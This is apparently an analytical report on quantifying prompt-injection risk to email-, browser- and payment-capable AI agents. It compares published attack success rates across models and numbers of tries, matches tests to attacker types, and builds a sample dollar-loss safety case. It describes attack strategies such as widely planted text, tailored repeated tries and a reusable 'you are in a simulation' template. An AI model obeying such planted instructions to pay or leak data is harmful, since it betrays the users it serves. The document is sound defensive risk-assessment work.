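If a developer cuts the compliance rate from 1% to 0.1%, a thief who plants text widely captures 90% fewer agents. The targeted attacker can restore the 63% chance of success by making 1,000 tries instead of 100, but whether that is practical depends on whether anyone would notice 1,000 emails to one finance director. Limiting the number of tries can therefore protect a chosen victim about as well as lowering the rate. The compliance rate alone is a poor measure of the risk to that person, because the risk also depends on the number of tries.

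### Why tries are not independent

The formula is only a starting point, because real tries depend on one another in ways that can push the answer up or down.

Treating every try as an independent 1% chance overstates the risk when some victims are harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all agents never obey and the other half obey 2% of the time, for an average of 1%. After 100 tries on one agent, the attacker has an 87% chance of success if it is in the weaker half and none otherwise, or 43% overall instead of 63%. The same calculation also overstates the risk when the attacker keeps rewording one trick. In the experiment that Help Net Security reports, by the researchers' own measure, both automated tools had mostly stopped producing new kinds of attack early in training. One tool's makers admitted that it had passed its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant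 text.

Published results for several of Anthropic's Claude models show this effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates from a test by Gray Swan, a company that tests and sells protection for AI systems. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for the two newer models.

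| Model | Success on 1 try | Number of tries | Observed success | Success if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, using a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

In each case, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, and the gap was widest after many tries. The agent probably resists almost every attack in some scenarios and fails after a few tries in others.

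*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a large public competition in which 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded. Spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, that is about 324 attempts each. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Part of the difference may be because participants concentrated on some scenarios more than others.

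The formula understates the risk when attackers learn from failure. If the chance of success starts at 1% per try and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is over 99%, compared with 63% if it had stayed at 1%. In the competition, the success rate against several models rose after participants had made a few thousand attempts, possibly because they had found strategies that worked and reused them. One participant wrote all 63 versions of a template that told the agent it was inside a simulation. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

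The independence assumption also fails when an attacker plants text widely. The estimate of 1,000 captured agents out of 100,000 assumes that each agent decides separately, but many of them run on the same model and read the same text. When the competition's organisers reran successful attacks against the models they had originally worked on, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. An attacker who plants a text that has already worked could therefore do far better than the average suggests. A 50% success rate would capture 50,000 of the 100,000 agents, but that is an extreme case, because the competition's attacks were fitted to particular conversations that an attacker on the open web can't see.

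### Which attacker each test represents

Results for Opus 4.5 show how much a compliance rate depends on the assumed attacker. Competition participants succeeded on 0.5% of attempts, where success required hiding the attack from the user. When the organisers tried 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks worked 4.7% of the time. In Anthropic's own web browser test, an adaptive attacker with 100 tries in each environment succeeded on 8.0% of attempts against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

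The 1.4% is a success rate across attempts, not across environments. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. If the same few environments accounted for every success, that chance could be close to 1.4%. A deployer who wants to protect particular people needs to know which case is closer to the truth.

For newer models, the most common published measure is the chance of at least one success within 15 tries. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic developed the test for this with Gray Swan and government institutes in the UK and the US. The test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 stored attacks, and replaced an older one on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. In late 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* began publishing results for many developers' models. Gray Swan keeps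 the Tracker's test items private and takes attacks from its own public competitions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the latest figures.

| Model | Developer | Attacked successfully within 15 tries | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% | iAfrica |
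| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The two sources may describe slightly different versions of the test, which could explain small differences between their figures but not a gap as large as 2% to 94%.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in content succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of such attacks. Neither figure comes with a number of tries, so a deployer can't tell from it how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

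A model's resistance to attack can vary by setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers given 200 tries at its screen-based version succeeded 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks, or 2.09% with safeguards. The attacker or the tasks may have become harder, so the later model isn't necessarily worse.

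The best recent result is for browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations agents face, the true share of vulnerable situations could be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and attackers don't choose situations at random.

A model with a low attack success rate on one set of attacks may have a higher rate on another. PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against attacks, tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. In *FrontierBreach*, it claims to have the only known test with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% attack success rate for the same model casts doubt on the claim that PromptArmor's test is the only one.

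The table matches each test to the real attacker it most resembles.

| Test | Closest real attacker | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues' summaries of real pages | A careless person planting text for any agent | Agents with tools, and competent thieves |
| Gray Swan's 15 tries | Someone with a stock of attacks that worked elsewhere | Rewriting the attack for one victim |
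| The public competition | Someone who knows the victim's conversation and which action to trigger | Follow-up messages after the agent responds |
| Anthropic's 100 tries in a browser | A persistent attacker who adapts | Email and other ways in |
| Nasr and colleagues' attacks | A well-funded attacker, sometimes with inside knowledge | What the attack costs and whether anyone would pay it |

None of these tests covers an attacker who plants a false memory in one session and exploits it in another. In the surveyed benchmarks, Chu found no test of attacks that carry over between sessions.

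Good defences can help even against persistent attackers. Help Net Security reports that the same researchers trained small models to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were vulnerable. A deployer who quoted only the 0.5% figure would account only for attackers who give up after one try.

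### A sample argument

Suppose a company offers an assistant that reads email, browses the web and pays invoices for a million people. A thousand of them are finance clerks, executives and others whose agents can reach something valuable. The company wants to show that the expected loss from outside attackers over the next six months is less than $250,000. The figures are invented unless a source is named.

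| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attackers will cost at most $58,000 | Logs of planted text that agents have read, tests of that text on agents with tools, and a tenfold margin for growth | Planting grows more than tenfold, or one text captures far more agents than assumed |
| Tailored attacks on ordinary users will cost at most $40,000. The attacker knows the user's address and product, has 15 tries and spends $5 per victim | Tests with 15 tries, after practice on an ordinary account, and a $200 payment limit | Attackers reach more than 10,000 users, or the company raises the limit |
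| Tailored attacks on the 1,000 high-value users will cost at most $100,000. The attacker knows the user's work and suppliers, has 100 tries and spends up to $50,000 | A red team with the same knowledge and budget, and a $20,000 limit on payments to new recipients | The red team succeeds too often, someone finds a way round the limit, or many more users come under attack |
| No planted text changes what the assistant remembers | The software saves nothing from outside text to memory unless the user approves it | A test in which planted text gets into memory without approval |

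The claim about untargeted attackers follows Herley. If each of the million agents opens 1,000 pages and encounters planted text as often as it appeared in the archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, the agents will encounter it about 8,000 times in total. The company should replace this estimate with one from its own logs as soon as it can, because its agents don't visit pages at random.

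Google's 32% rise over three months would multiply planting by about 1.7 in six months. The company allows for a factor of ten, or 80,000 encounters. If agents obey 1% of the time, 5% of the resulting payments get past the user, and each is for $200, the loss is

80,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × $200 = $8,000

This estimate treats every planted instruction as attempted theft, which overstates the danger from today's pranks. But it assumes that no single text works unusually well. The company therefore adds the case of one page that an attacker has tested in advance. If 10,000 agents read the page and half obey it, this adds $50,000 to the cost (10,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 × $200).

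For tailored attacks on ordinary users, the company assumes that attackers try 10,000 people, succeed against 2% of them and take $200 from each victim, for a total of $40,000. The company has to measure the 2% by testing the whole assistant, including its payment confirmations, because a published rate for the model alone leaves those out.

The claim about high-value users follows Nasr and colleagues. The company has no useful count of attacks on these users, so it assumes that 100 of the 1,000 users face a capable attacker, whether or not anyone has seen one. It hires a red team and gives it the names of the victim's suppliers, a copy of the system and time to practise. The team then gets 100 live tries against each of 60 work set-ups.

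If they break none of the 60, the company can say with 95% confidence that such an attacker would succeed against fewer than 5% of similar set-ups. The expected loss is then at most

100 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $100,000

If the testers break even one of the 60 set-ups, the upper bound rises to about 7.7% and the loss to about $154,000. Adding the other $98,000 brings the total to slightly more than $250,000, and the argument fails. The set-ups must also differ from one another, and the testers must use different techniques, or the effective sample is smaller than 60.

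The least certain figure is the 100 users under attack. The company can't determine the true number, but it can calculate how far off its estimate can be before the total reaches $250,000. With everything else unchanged, the total stays below that amount until attackers target 152 users.

A critic who shares Nasr and colleagues' view would object that a real attacker may not stop at 100 tries. If all 100 attacks succeeded, the loss would be $2 million. The company can respond by lowering the limit on payments to new recipients. At $1,500 per user, even complete success would cost $150,000, and the argument would no longer depend on the model resisting anyone. Finance clerks would then have to approve many more payments, but a higher limit would make the safety case rely more on the red team's result.

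The company would also need a similar claim for stolen data, with a limit on where the assistant can send it, because the harm of exposing a journalist's sources can't be measured in dollars.

### When the assumptions should expire

An agent may attract few attackers today because it has little worth stealing. In the earlier worked example, a $500 tailored attack broke even only if the victim could lose $10,000. Nobody who wants money would mount it against an assistant that can pay at most $200. Suppose the company sees no tailored attacks for a year and then raises the limit to $20,000. The same attack becomes profitable, and the year without attacks is evidence only about the risk at the $200 limit.

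A company should not use a lack of past attacks to justify giving an agent more privilege, because added privilege is the change most likely to attract them. Whenever it grants more privilege, it should stop relying on its old attack count and give the new privilege to a small group of users first. This check is limited, because attackers may not target the new privilege until many users have it.

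Test results also go out of date, and the risk can rise or fall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 appeared in May, and by July its successor, Opus 5, had cut the 15-try rate from 5.5% to 2.0%. Anthropic lists prompt injection as the area of agent safety where Opus 5 improved most. But a deployer who switches to a cheaper model could face a much higher rate. Attackers improve too, and a test that models now pass easily may stop revealing their weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already reached the ceiling of commonly used tests, and describes training an automated attacker to find new weaknesses.

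Anthropic expects to publish its risk reports, which cover catastrophic risks from its models, every three to six months. That is a reasonable maximum for claims about outside attackers as well. In the sample argument, the company should redo the relevant claim when any of these things happens:

- The assistant gets a new tool, a higher payment limit or a new payment method.
- The company changes the model, or its supplier updates it.
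- Planted instructions in the logs reach four times the level at the last review, well before the tenfold margin runs out.
- The company detects tailored attacks on 75 high-value users. If it sees about half of such attacks, the true number is close to the 152 that would defeat the argument.
- Somebody publishes an attack that works on the same model in many scenarios.
- A victim of a similar assistant confirms a theft, even at another company.
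- Six months pass without any of the above.

Most of these triggers concern privileges and attempts, because victims may not be confirmed until long after a campaign starts. When a trigger occurs, the company should go back to the last limits its argument supported until it has new evidence. Otherwise the assistant would keep its new powers while nobody knows who is attacking it.
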